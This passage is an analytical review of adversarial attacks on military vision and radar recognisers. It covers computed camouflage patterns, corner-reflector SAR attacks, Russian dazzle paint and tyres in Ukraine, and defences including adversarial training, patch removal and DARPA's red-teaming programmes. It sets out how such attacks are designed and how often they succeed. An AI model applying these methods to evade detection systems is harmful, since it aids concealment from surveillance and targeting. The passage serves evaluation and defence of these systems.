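Much of the difficulty comes from using one pattern for all vehicles and heights. The researchers chose 24 views from almost directly above and computed a separate printable pattern for each. All 24 fooled the segmentation network, whereas the single pattern succeeded in 42% of the same views. Altitude made an even larger difference. In views from nearly overhead, the single pattern's success rate against that network was 69% below 30 metres and 4% above 50 metres. The rate also fell to zero when the viewing angle was more than 60 degrees from vertical. If detectors behaved similarly, such a pattern would do little against a surveillance drone but might affect an attack drone in its last seconds of flight.

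The researchers also printed the decal for two die-cast model vehicles. A photograph doesn't record absolute size, so a small model seen from nearby can stand in for a real vehicle seen from a proportionally greater distance. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, and 21 of these corresponded to heights within the simulated range. The decal didn't hide the vehicle in any of the 21. If each pair is a separate trial, the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is

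$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/21}\approx 13.3\%$$

The simulation had given 12.1% for near-vertical views, so the photographs can't show whether the decal was less effective in reality. Even this limit is too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and counting each position as one trial would raise it to about 35%. The decal's one success came in a photograph equivalent to a lower height than any in the simulation. That fits the altitude results, but one success is too little evidence to estimate a rate.

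The researchers cite two studies, one by Hartnett and colleagues and one by Woo and Lee, as independent findings of the same gap between computer and field results. Woo and Lee's study provides less support than this implies, because its outdoor figures come from Du and colleagues, who reported that their attack did carry over to the field.

### Radar attacks exist only in simulation

An attacker can alter a SAR image with corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles. Each reflector sends radar pulses back towards their source and so appears as a bright point in the image. Earlier simulated attacks depended on the attacker knowing the radar's viewing direction and aiming the reflectors at it, but a crew on the ground would rarely know that direction.

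Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, removed that assumption. They modelled how the echo from each reflector changes with the viewing angle and ran the modelled echoes through the steps a radar uses to form an image. Their program then searched for reflector positions and orientations that worked across a range of viewing angles, much as Athalye and colleagues had averaged over views of their turtle. With four reflectors on and around the target and full access to the network, the attack fooled AConvNet, which is often used in SAR research, 69.1% of the time.

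Lemeire and colleagues point out that people find SAR images hard to read, so a radar attack needs less visual subtlety than a painted one. They also say that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR recogniser. Their simulation can't prove that real reflectors beside a real hull would produce the modelled echoes, or that soldiers could place them accurately enough on rough ground. The 69.1% result also doesn't show what would happen against an unknown network trained on images from a different radar. Even if the recogniser mislabelled the target, four new bright points might draw attention to the site. Hartnett and colleagues' patterns also looked very effective at first, but less so when filmed in the desert, and optical patterns are much easier to test than radar ones.

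### How much does an attacker need to know?

In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues judged that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They imagined a near-future conflict in which American forces search for one valuable enemy asset with cameras, SAR and intercepted signals, and people review only what the software detects. All five researchers from the desert trial also worked on this report, so the two sources aren't independent.

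One of their reasons is that the attacker needs to know a lot about the model. They tested this by using the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues to attack a small network that sorted tiny everyday photographs into ten classes.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| The network itself, with its weights | 8% |
| Its training images and design | 10% |
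| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training images only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

These numbers don't support the argument very well. An attacker who knew neither the model's design nor its training images still did 85% as much damage as one with full access. Blurring the attacker's own training images to imitate a different camera weakened the attack by only two more points. But the attack used digital noise, not a printed pattern, and van Lier and colleagues' noise lost far more of its effect on images from a different sensor. Zhang and colleagues at RAND warn that results will vary by case and recommend that the Pentagon repeat the test on its own models.

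The field trials suggest that attackers often find it harder to learn the conditions in the field than the details of the model. Hartnett and colleagues had the exact detectors and their training images, but still failed because their pattern didn't match the height, camera and light on the day. An enemy would have to estimate these for sensors it doesn't control, and would rarely get to see the result. Even a successful attack may not work for long. The RAND team estimates that an army could develop a fix within days or weeks and distribute it within hours, although noticing the attack may depend on luck.

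### When is ordinary concealment cheaper?

Printing a pattern costs little, but gathering the intelligence, computing the pattern and testing it can be expensive. A tarpaulin or a garage requires none of this and hides a vehicle from both human analysts and every optical detector. The RAND team concludes that such methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than computed patterns. Hartnett and colleagues add that a computed pattern is worth taking seriously only if it works at least about as well as simple camouflage or decoys. They note that a vandal could cover a stop sign with a bag instead of using the stickers that researchers often test.

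Armies already use nets and decoys in combat, so a computed pattern is worth using only if it adds something to them. It might help a vehicle that has to leave cover to move or fire. None of these trials compared a computed pattern with a camouflage net on the same vehicle, so the claim that concealment works better rests on judgement and on the failure of the desert patterns. The RAND report also left out decoys that use computed patterns. These could be more practical, since the desert patterns were best at adding false boxes in computer tests.

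RAND's point about knowledge may be weaker for detectors built on public models. Du and colleagues list open-source detectors among the cases in which an attacker would have full access, and Hartnett and colleagues themselves expect many fielded detectors to be lightly fine-tuned public models. The digital attacks by Arakelyan and colleagues suggest that knowing only the public part of such a detector may be almost enough to attack it. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on defending aerial car detectors, uses Du and colleagues' roof patch and treats attacks computed on a different model as the most practical option for an attacker.

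Better simulation also reduces the work. Du and colleagues took 1,280 photographs to compute and refine patterns for two places. A modern rendering program can produce thousands of views of a vehicle, with the exact height and angle of each, and a measured ink chart shows which colours will survive printing. But the decal researchers had both tools, along with RetinaNet's weights, and their pattern still barely outperformed an ordinary decal against RetinaNet. Public models and simulators make it easier to attempt an attack and to find out in advance that it won't work, but they don't increase the number of pixels a roof occupies in the image or make one pattern work at every height.

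## What have recent wars shown?

In the war in Ukraine, Russian forces have tried to deceive machine vision with white paint and old tyres. Such cheap changes are often reported, but reports of patterns computed to fool a recogniser are hard to find. A photograph of a painted truck does not show why it was painted or whether the paint worked. Evidence of the purpose has to come from the people responsible or someone who knows their reasons. Measuring the effect would require comparing how often recognisers find altered and unaltered vehicles in the same conditions.

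| Case | Evidence of an attempt | Evidence of intention | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks in stripes or swirls | Photographs | Pro-Russian bloggers state it | Opposing claims, no figures |
| Truck in civilian colours | Ukrainian strike video | Ukrainian side alleges it | One truck found and hit |
| Tyres on bombers | Satellite images | Western analysts infer it | A US official's general remark |
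| Aircraft and submarines painted on the ground | Press reports | Journalists infer it | – |
| Shaded warships in Crimea | Press reports | Journalists infer it | – |

### The striped trucks

The painted trucks drew attention at the end of May 2026. *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* (Khomenko) relayed a report of 30 May about a single KamAZ truck painted black and white. Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described pictures of KamAZ and Ural trucks. Some had roughly straight zebra stripes and others a swirling, leaf-like design, and the paint covered even the wheels and tyres. The patterns resemble dazzle camouflage, which the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917 so that German submarine crews would misjudge the ships' course and speed.

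There is fairly good evidence of the paint's purpose. A Russian military blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) called it an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. The Russian site www1.ru, in *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), identified the drone as the Hornet, though it cited only "available information". Neither the blogger nor the site represented the units that painted the trucks.

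The Hornet is an American-made polystyrene attack drone that Ukraine has used since spring 2026 against supply trucks far behind the front. The broadcaster RFE/RL gives its price as $6,000, while Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, relaying The Telegraph, gives about $4,600. According to Vesti.bg, the drone's developers trained it on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment, and the drone uses the Starlink satellite network to resist jamming. The software may flag an object, the operator selects it, and the drone then flies into it without further steering. One person could therefore supervise several drones at once. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* describes footage of the drone using automated targeting against trucks in April, before the paint appeared.

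Forest green paint and the "Z" on Russian vehicles would be obvious clues for a detector trained on the war. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a detector's training images would certainly affect its performance. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that dazzle paint pushes a vehicle "out of distribution". Snow or a new viewing angle also causes distribution shift, but here the enemy causes it deliberately.

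De Cubber also pointed out that military detectors need narrow limits on what they detect, because one trained on military buses shouldn't react to school buses. Hornets look for targets on roads that civilian and military vehicles share. A detector that has to tell an army truck from a similar civilian one may rely heavily on the paint, which would make repainting more likely to cause errors.

Neither expert reported a test on a Ukrainian model. The closest laboratory evidence comes from Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, who tested simulated cars. Random patterns hid relatively few of the cars, which suggests that paint has a modest effect when its pattern hasn't been computed to fool a detector. But civilian cars come in many colours, so detectors trained on them have probably learned to ignore paint to some extent, while a detector trained almost entirely on green trucks may not have.

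### Did the paint work?

Ukrainian officers say the zebra pattern on Russian vehicles didn't protect them from drones. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, promised to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos", according to United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*. He has an obvious interest in sounding confident, and he was talking about whether drones can strike the trucks, not whether software can recognise them.

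Russian troops also reportedly repainted a truck in bright civilian colours to deceive AI-guided drones. Ukraine's SIGNUM battalion found it carrying rockets and destroyed it, according to Censor.NET's *Дронарі SIGNUM уразили замасковану російську вантажівку з боєприпасами для РСЗВ "Ураган"*. The report credits the drone's operators with finding the truck, so the strike doesn't show whether a detector would have missed it.

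Strike videos are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 plain trucks and 100 striped ones use the same road, and the paint halves the number that drones find, from 60 to 30. The Ukrainian unit could then publish 30 videos of burning striped trucks, and each would look like proof that the paint was useless. Vesti.bg reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. Nobody can tell from such a count whether the paint works without also knowing how many painted and unpainted trucks got through.

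Human operators complicate the question further. Newdick notes that the striped trucks are far more conspicuous to people than ordinary ones. Let $a$ be the chance that the software flags a truck and $h$ the chance that an operator spots it unaided. If the two are independent,

$$P(\text{found})=1-(1-a)(1-h)$$

In an invented but plausible example with an attentive operator, $a=0.6$ and $h=0.3$ for a plain truck, which gives a 72% chance of being found. If stripes cut $a$ to 0.2 but raise $h$ to 0.6, the chance is still 68%. If the operator is instead supervising several drones and rarely looks at any one picture, $h$ might be only 0.05 for the plain truck and 0.1 for the striped one. The chances are then 62% and 28%. The same paint could therefore make little difference against a closely watched drone but greatly reduce the chance of being found by a largely automated one.

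Brave1, the Ukrainian state initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike, but some experts suggested that the Hornet drone can find and hit targets by itself. Even if Brave1 is right, the paint could work earlier, while the software is searching. In July 2026, Humphreys's laboratory, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, wrote in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* that remote operators still flew battlefield drones but that AI would soon take on more of the work.

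Thermal cameras may also defeat the paint. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) calls dazzle useless against them, but an expert comment published by the British defence institute RUSI, in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), says the outcome depends on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras and on whether the paint reduces the heat signature.

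Even good records may not settle such a question. Fast Company cites a 1918 British Admiralty analysis that counted sailings as well as attacks. Submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships on 1.47% of sailings and plain ships on 1.12%, but 43% of the painted ships hit by torpedoes sank, compared with 54% of the plain ones. If the same share of attacks had resulted in hits for both groups, the two differences would roughly cancel, since $1.47\times 0.43\approx 0.63$ and $1.12\times 0.54\approx 0.60$.

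### How long can a pattern last?

Once Ukraine has trained a detector on enough pictures of striped trucks, the stripes are no longer unfamiliar to it. Humphreys told RFE/RL that this would take thousands of images, after which Russia could change the paint and start the cycle again. Suppose Russia introduces a new pattern every $T$ weeks, and Ukraine needs $L$ weeks to film it, label the images, retrain the model and install it on drones. If $L$ is shorter than $T$, each pattern works for a fraction $L/T$ of the time it is in use. If Russia changed the pattern every 12 weeks and Ukraine took three weeks to update its drones, the paint would protect the trucks for a quarter of the time.

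Filming could take the most time, because a pattern used on only a handful of trucks appears in few images. According to UNIAN's summary, The Economist expects models to learn the stripes once striped trucks are common enough to appear in the training data. A pattern would therefore work longest if few crews used it, but then it would protect few trucks. Ukraine could get images sooner by rendering striped trucks from 3D models, as Fokkinga and colleagues did for other military vehicles, so perhaps most of the thousands of images Humphreys mentions would not have to show real trucks.

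Brave1 says in a 7 June post, which the Bulgarian outlet Darik News reproduced, that Ukraine is adapting "even faster" than Russia. Brave1 did not say how long adapting takes, and it declined to discuss specifics with RFE/RL. It also has reason to discourage Russian crews from painting more trucks. The RAND team's estimate that a fix would take days or weeks was a judgement about the American military, not a measurement from Ukraine. Foreign companies that train on Ukraine's archive may adapt more slowly, because Ukraine releases the images to them after a delay.

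It is also unclear whether the cycle has begun. RFE/RL suggested that the swirling pattern might be a step beyond the zebra stripes, but Newdick had described both patterns on 1 June, two days after the first report of a painted truck. Ukraine could hardly have retrained its models in two days, so different units probably painted their trucks differently.

Repainting can also help the other side. Newdick points out that Ukraine could train a drone to target the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Ukraine can't counter civilian colours simply by adding pictures of the disguised trucks to the training data, because a detector retrained to attack brightly coloured trucks would be more dangerous to real civilian ones.

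### Tyres on bombers and aircraft on the ground

Russia began covering parked bombers with tyres around August 2023. A satellite image from 28 August shows them on the wings and body of a Tu-95 at the Engels-2 air base. More than a year later, DroneXL (2024), citing The Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya in the Arctic. The crews evidently thought the practice worth continuing, but this is weak evidence that the tyres worked, because old tyres are cheap.

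Russia has not explained the tyres, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* Business Insider reported that some observers thought the tyres were shields against explosions. The standard explanation rests largely on a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, at a discussion in September 2024. She said that if someone puts tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

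The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented Moore's remark as confirmation of a theory the site had put forward a year earlier. The remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse vision models, since Moore was well placed to know. It is weaker evidence about Russia's reasons, and it doesn't show that tyres ever saved a bomber. Moore offered the tyres as a "classic unclassified example" in a wider talk about AI, and in the quoted remarks she gave no failure rate and named no weapon.

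The remedy also depends on the weapon. Some missiles compare the camera's view with a stored picture of the target, and their users could in principle load a newer picture that includes the tyres. A trained detector would need new training examples. Xataka On notes that developers could use images of tyre-covered aircraft for this, but that Russia could then switch to some other object. According to Newdick, Moore said programmers could spend a great deal of time on such changes for very little gain.

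Retraining on these images could also teach the detector to rely on the tyres, as with the panel on the tank's roof, if every bomber in the new images has tyres on its wings. Russia could then remove the tyres or put them on a decoy. Oleniak's *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* appears to describe such decoys, with tyres laid on pictures of aircraft as well as on real ones. The decoys don't show why Russia put tyres on real aircraft, because a convincing picture of a tyre-covered bomber needs tyres whatever their purpose.

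RFE/RL reports that Russia has painted outlines of submarines and aircraft at its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete. The paintings have no height or engine heat, so they should work best against weapons that rely on ordinary cameras. They may equally have been meant to fool people studying satellite photographs. Newdick adds that Russia painted shading on its warships in Crimea to break up their outlines, which he attributes to the same concern about image-matching weapons. Neither account cites a Russian statement of purpose.

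### What Ukrainian developers report

Ihor Matviyuk estimated in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets, because they are camouflaged. This is the closest thing to a measured effect from the front, but he gave the estimate two months before the striped trucks appeared and did not tie it to deception aimed at software. He told Military Times that autonomous targeting is effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". He gave no figure for uncamouflaged targets, so nobody can calculate from his estimate how much of the shortfall camouflage causes.

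Matviyuk's company, Aero Center, builds semi-autonomous drones. A low figure for automatic targeting is more believable from him because it is poor advertising for the company. But it also supports the company's practice of leaving the final strike to an operator, which Matviyuk defends as a way to protect civilians. He says Aero Center is working to reduce the operator's role, though.

Ukraine's defence ministry, which wants foreign companies to use its training archive, claims a higher figure, 70%. Both figures could be right if they describe different systems, or if one is for vehicles in the open and the other is for vehicles under nets.

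### Why computed patches hardly appear

A crew painting white stripes on a truck doesn't need to know anything about the detector. If stripes work because training images show plain green trucks, they may work to some degree against every model trained on such images. The desert trial showed that a computed pattern needs a good estimate of the drone's height and camera, as well as a model to optimise against. The painters also lose little if the stripes fail, at least until a human operator notices them.

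Crews also can't easily learn from results. Drivers who arrive safely don't know whether a drone overlooked them, chose another truck or never flew over the road. They can keep using a crude pattern in case it helps, but someone trying to refine a computed pattern would need to know how the detector responded.

Some computed patterns may have gone unrecognised, because a photograph doesn't show how a pattern was designed, and a program could produce stripes or swirls. But the trucks differ from one another, and the white paint seems in places to go straight over the factory green. These details suggest improvisation, as Newdick also concludes.

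Secrecy hides further evidence of how well such attacks work. Bloggers notice a truck painted with zebra stripes, but they might miss a small printed square on a roof, and an army that knew the square worked would keep quiet about it. Ukraine has equally good reason not to publish what its drones fail to recognize. This secrecy also makes the lack of confirmed poisoning cases hard to interpret. Ukraine's flight recordings could show whether the stripes worked, but only if someone searches them for trucks that the software failed to mark.

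## How far can recognisers be hardened and tested?

An army can retrain its detector after the enemy introduces new camouflage, but it can also prepare in advance, for example by training the detector on simulated attacks or adding software that looks for adversarial patches. Many published defences of this kind failed against attackers who knew how they worked, so a defence's score means little unless we know who tried to break it and how.

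### Training on the attack

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while training it and teach it the right answers for the altered images. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with writing this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

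The inner part is the evasion attacker's search for the most damaging small change to an image. The outer part is the developer's choice of weights $\theta$ that keep the average loss low on those worst cases. No program can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with several gradient steps on each batch of images, then trains on the altered images. With ten attack steps per batch, training takes about 11 times as much computing as usual.

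Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and a linear model helps to explain why. The worst attack on such a model lowers its score by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, where $w_i$ is the weight on pixel $i$. Training against that attack tends to shrink the weights, including those on pixels that each help only a little. Thousands of these pixels together can provide good evidence in an ordinary image, and the hardened model makes less use of that evidence.

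In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

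| Test | Largest change per pixel | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable, because Bunzel found an ordinary model of the same design for each of the 30 entries. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary model scored 99.5% on clean images. Some of the difference in clean accuracy comes from the models' designs rather than their training.

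The CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's study end in 2024, so 75% may not be the best result to date. RobustBench is still the reference benchmark, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). A perfect score is probably unattainable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and showed people the altered images that its model got wrong. People also got many of these images wrong, which suggests that the attack had sometimes removed the information needed to tell what the picture showed.

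An army can learn little from these figures about paint or printed patterns. Van Lier and colleagues used the 8/255 limit for noise in the camera feed, and a patch isn't bound by it. The leaderboard also covers only classifiers, not detectors.

### Hardening an aerial detector with few images

Adversarial training is harder for detectors, especially with little data. *ARMOR* describes a less demanding substitute, which its researchers tested on Du and colleagues' footage of the side street. They trained on the first 780 of the 843 frames and tested on the last 63. They also tried adversarial training on this small dataset, but it was unstable and gave bad results in every setting. In earlier work they cite, adversarial training cut a detector's clean mAP by 36%.

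ARMOR has three training phases:

1. Fine-tune the detector in the ordinary way, with simulated weather added to the images.
2. Black out everything outside the labelled boxes, paste a patch of random pixels onto the middle of each car, and continue training.
3. Mix the original images back in, because a detector trained only on blacked-out scenes learns that anything not black is a car.

The researchers then tested a YOLOv3 detector with computed roof patches. A transferred patch is computed against the public starting model by an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. A defence-aware patch is computed against the finished detector. The scores are the detector's average confidence in the real cars, and the usual threshold is 0.5.

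| Scene and patch | Starting model | Ordinary fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Side street, transferred | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Side street, defence-aware | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Car park from a drone, no patch | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Car park from a drone, transferred | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Car park from a drone, defence-aware | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
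| Side street, printed patch (transferred) | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The drone collection has only 541 images, so the method works with little data. The printed patch gave much the same result as the digital one. Blacking out the background helped most, raising confidence under the defence-aware patch from 0.25 to 0.59 before the third phase. The same step might help radar recognisers that identify vehicles by the ground around them, but these tests covered only cars in ordinary video.

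ARMOR's advantage is smaller than it appears from the confidence scores. Against the defence-aware patch in the side street, average precision was 0.95 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.97 with ARMOR. A detector with low confidence but high average precision still ranks the cars above nearly everything else in the picture. An operator could therefore have lowered the confidence threshold and detected most of them with few false alarms, at least with a fixed camera on a familiar street.

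The researchers also varied the attack, and the strongest version cut ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. In a test with moving palm-sized model cars, ARMOR did better than ordinary fine-tuning against a printed patch (0.59 against 0.23) but worse with no patch (0.65 against 0.95), which would be a drawback for a drone chasing a truck. The training images had no motion blur, and a detector that relies more on the car itself may be affected more when the car looks different.

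### Removing patches at run time

Other defences leave the detector unchanged and clean each frame before detection. They look for a region that resembles a patch and blank it out. SAC uses a neural network trained to find patches, while Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, meaning dense and unpredictable detail. PAD, which Liezenga and colleagues adapted to screen training data, looks for regions that share little information with their surroundings and respond differently to compression.

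An attacker who knows this can make the patch smoother, so that it resembles the rest of the scene. In the *ARMOR* tests, PAD raised average confidence under the transferred patch only from 0.36 to 0.48. In one example, PAD found and covered only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch was covered. PAD's hardest test used a patch computed against the detector alone, so an attacker who also took PAD into account might reduce detection further.

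Removal also gives the enemy a new way to hide. If software blanks out anything suspicious, a crew could cover a tank with a suspicious pattern so that the software erases the tank from the image. Marking the blanked area on the operator's screen would reduce this risk, but it wouldn't help a drone that searches without an operator.

JPEG compression and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small pieces of other pictures, show how such defences can fail. Guo and colleagues proposed both in 2018 to remove an attacker's changes from images, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke them the same year. Compression rounds numbers off, so a tiny change to a pixel often has no effect on the result. Ordinary attacks therefore had no useful gradient to follow and stalled, which made the defence look strong. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if compression had left the image unchanged,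 which is nearly true, and applied the real compression when they ran the model.

Developers often overstated how well their defences worked. *Auto-ART* recounts how Croce and Hein, who built AutoAttack, used it to re-test more than 50 defended models. The models' robustness was often more than 10 percentage points lower than reported.

### Guarantees against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits, whatever its pattern, can hide a given object. ObjectSeeker, one of the few for object detectors, draws lines across the image. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, each with a different side blacked out. It runs the detector on all the copies and combines the resulting detection boxes. If a small patch is at the front of a tank, at least one copy will hide the patch and still show most of the tank, so the patch can't affect the detector's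 output for that copy.

Ten horizontal and ten vertical lines would produce 40 extra copies of every frame, which is a lot for a small drone to process. Half-hidden objects may also cause more false alarms. An attacker who knows the method can put a second patch at the back of the tank, so that removing both patches also removes most of the vehicle. *ARMOR*, citing the developers of PAD, reports that ObjectSeeker fails against several patches or one large one. These attacks fall outside the limits of the proof, so they do not disprove it.

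Randomised smoothing makes many copies of a frame, adds different random noise to each and combines the detector's answers. It can guarantee an answer against any change whose total size, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each pixel by half the scale has a total size of

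$$\sqrt{400\times 0.5^2}=10$$

That is 20 times the limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The method can also require running the detector thousands of times per frame. At 25 frames a second, with 1,000 copies of each frame, that is 25,000 runs a second. In the side-street test, even a patch of random pixels cut the smoothed detector's confidence from 0.91 to 0.46.

### Combining cameras, infrared and radar

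A printed pattern may appear as a plain sheet in a thermal image, and radar doesn't register its colours. Combining sensors, known as sensor fusion, can therefore force an enemy to deceive more than one of them. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining their results.

Suppose an ordinary camera finds 80% of tanks, a thermal camera finds 70%, and their errors are independent. An enemy then attaches a patch that cuts the ordinary camera's rate to 10% but doesn't affect the thermal camera's.

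| Rule for reporting a tank | Found without the patch | Found with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Either camera detects it | 94% | 73% |
| Both cameras must detect it | 56% | 7% |

Reporting a tank when either camera detects one gives good protection against hiding, but the system also reports both cameras' false alarms, and a decoy has to deceive only one camera. Requiring both cameras to detect the tank makes decoys harder to use but hiding easier. An attacker who knows which rule is in use can choose whichever method is easier against it.

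Developers can also feed all the sensors' data into one network, which learns from the training data how to combine them. If the ordinary camera was nearly always more reliable in training, the network may largely ignore the thermal image, and a patch that fools the ordinary camera could then hide a tank that is obvious in infrared. An attacker with access to the network can use it to design one object that deceives every sensor. More simply, an attacker can use an insulating net, which hides a vehicle's shape from one camera and its heat from the other. The two cameras' errors also won't be fully independent, since thick fog affects both.

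### From GARD to SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to develop defences that would work against broad categories of attack. DARPA's *GARD* lists four public products:

- Armory, a virtual testbed for evaluating defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software for attacking and defending models
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how physical patches affect object detectors
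- a Google collection of "test dummies", each representing a common approach to defence

DARPA's GARD programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and some of its tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise and physical attacks, but he gave no figures for how well they worked on a military system. GARD's public products are mostly useful for measuring and comparing defences, which the field needed because so many results had been overstated.

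DARPA then started a programme to test military AI in realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* says that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", because nobody has demonstrated the known attacks in practice in operational settings. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to prospective contractors, the programme's manager said that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist. A red team is a group that plays the enemy, with permission, to find weaknesses.

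SABER's red team may combine physical tricks, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare. In one planned scenario, the team cuts a drone off from its human operator, then manipulates what its sensors receive to make its autonomous software err. Bastian lists eight points of attack between the sensor and the finished system. Patches are one, and several others are ways to corrupt training data.

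The plan has two nine-month exercises, the first with a self-driving ground vehicle and the second with a drone. The ground vehicle can use ordinary and thermal cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar, but the drone has an ordinary camera and possibly a thermal one, so an enemy would have fewer sensors to deceive. Recognisers built on large language or vision-language models will probably not be tested, because DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) rules out foundation models.

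DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million in February 2026, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

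The first four months are for planning, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. If the schedule began with the February awards, the ground exercise would have started in June 2026 and the drone exercise would follow in March 2027. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results.

Those results may not show directly how robust the vehicles are. Bastian defines the programme's main measure, the effectiveness of the red team, as

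$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

In the ground exercise, $P$ is the vehicle's average speed under attack divided by its speed without one. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of creating the attack, on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. If the weights are equal and an attack halves the vehicle's speed ($P=0.5$), with $T=0.4$ and $C=0.3$, then $R=2.5$. If the team later prepares the same attack in half the time, $T$ falls to 0.2 and $R$ rises to 3. This 20% increase is what the programme requires by the third experiment, but the team would achieve it without slowing the vehicle any further.

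### Red-teaming a fielded recogniser

An ordinary test set measures how often a detector errs on images like those it was trained on. An enemy looks for the conditions in which it errs most. If $A$ is the set of things an enemy can afford to do, an army needs to know

$$\max_{a\in A}\ \Pr\big(\text{error}\mid \text{enemy does } a\big)$$

A test set drawn from the training archive contains almost none of $A$. It includes at most what the enemy was doing when the cameras were recording. A red team tries some of the other possibilities, and the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure it causes. If the team causes no failures, the system may be robust, or the team may have lacked the time or skill to find a weakness.

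To test a reconnaissance drone, the red team would need the drone's actual camera, software and confidence threshold, and real vehicles. The team would fly the drone past a plain truck many times to measure the normal miss rate, then repeat the flights with the truck carrying a net, white stripes, a computed pattern and, for comparison, a random pattern of the same size, each in turn. The team should also record whether the operator noticed what the software missed.

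Such tests need a lot of flights. Suppose the drone normally misses 40% of trucks and a pattern raises this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.4)}{(0.6-0.4)^2}\approx 94$$

separate passes with the pattern and as many without it. Thousands of video frames from one pass don't replace them. Repeating the test at dusk, in snow and at three heights would take many hundreds of flights, so an army has to choose which conditions matter most. Simulation can help with that choice, but the desert trial by Hartnett and colleagues showed how badly computer results can mislead.

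### A duty to test and a standard to pass

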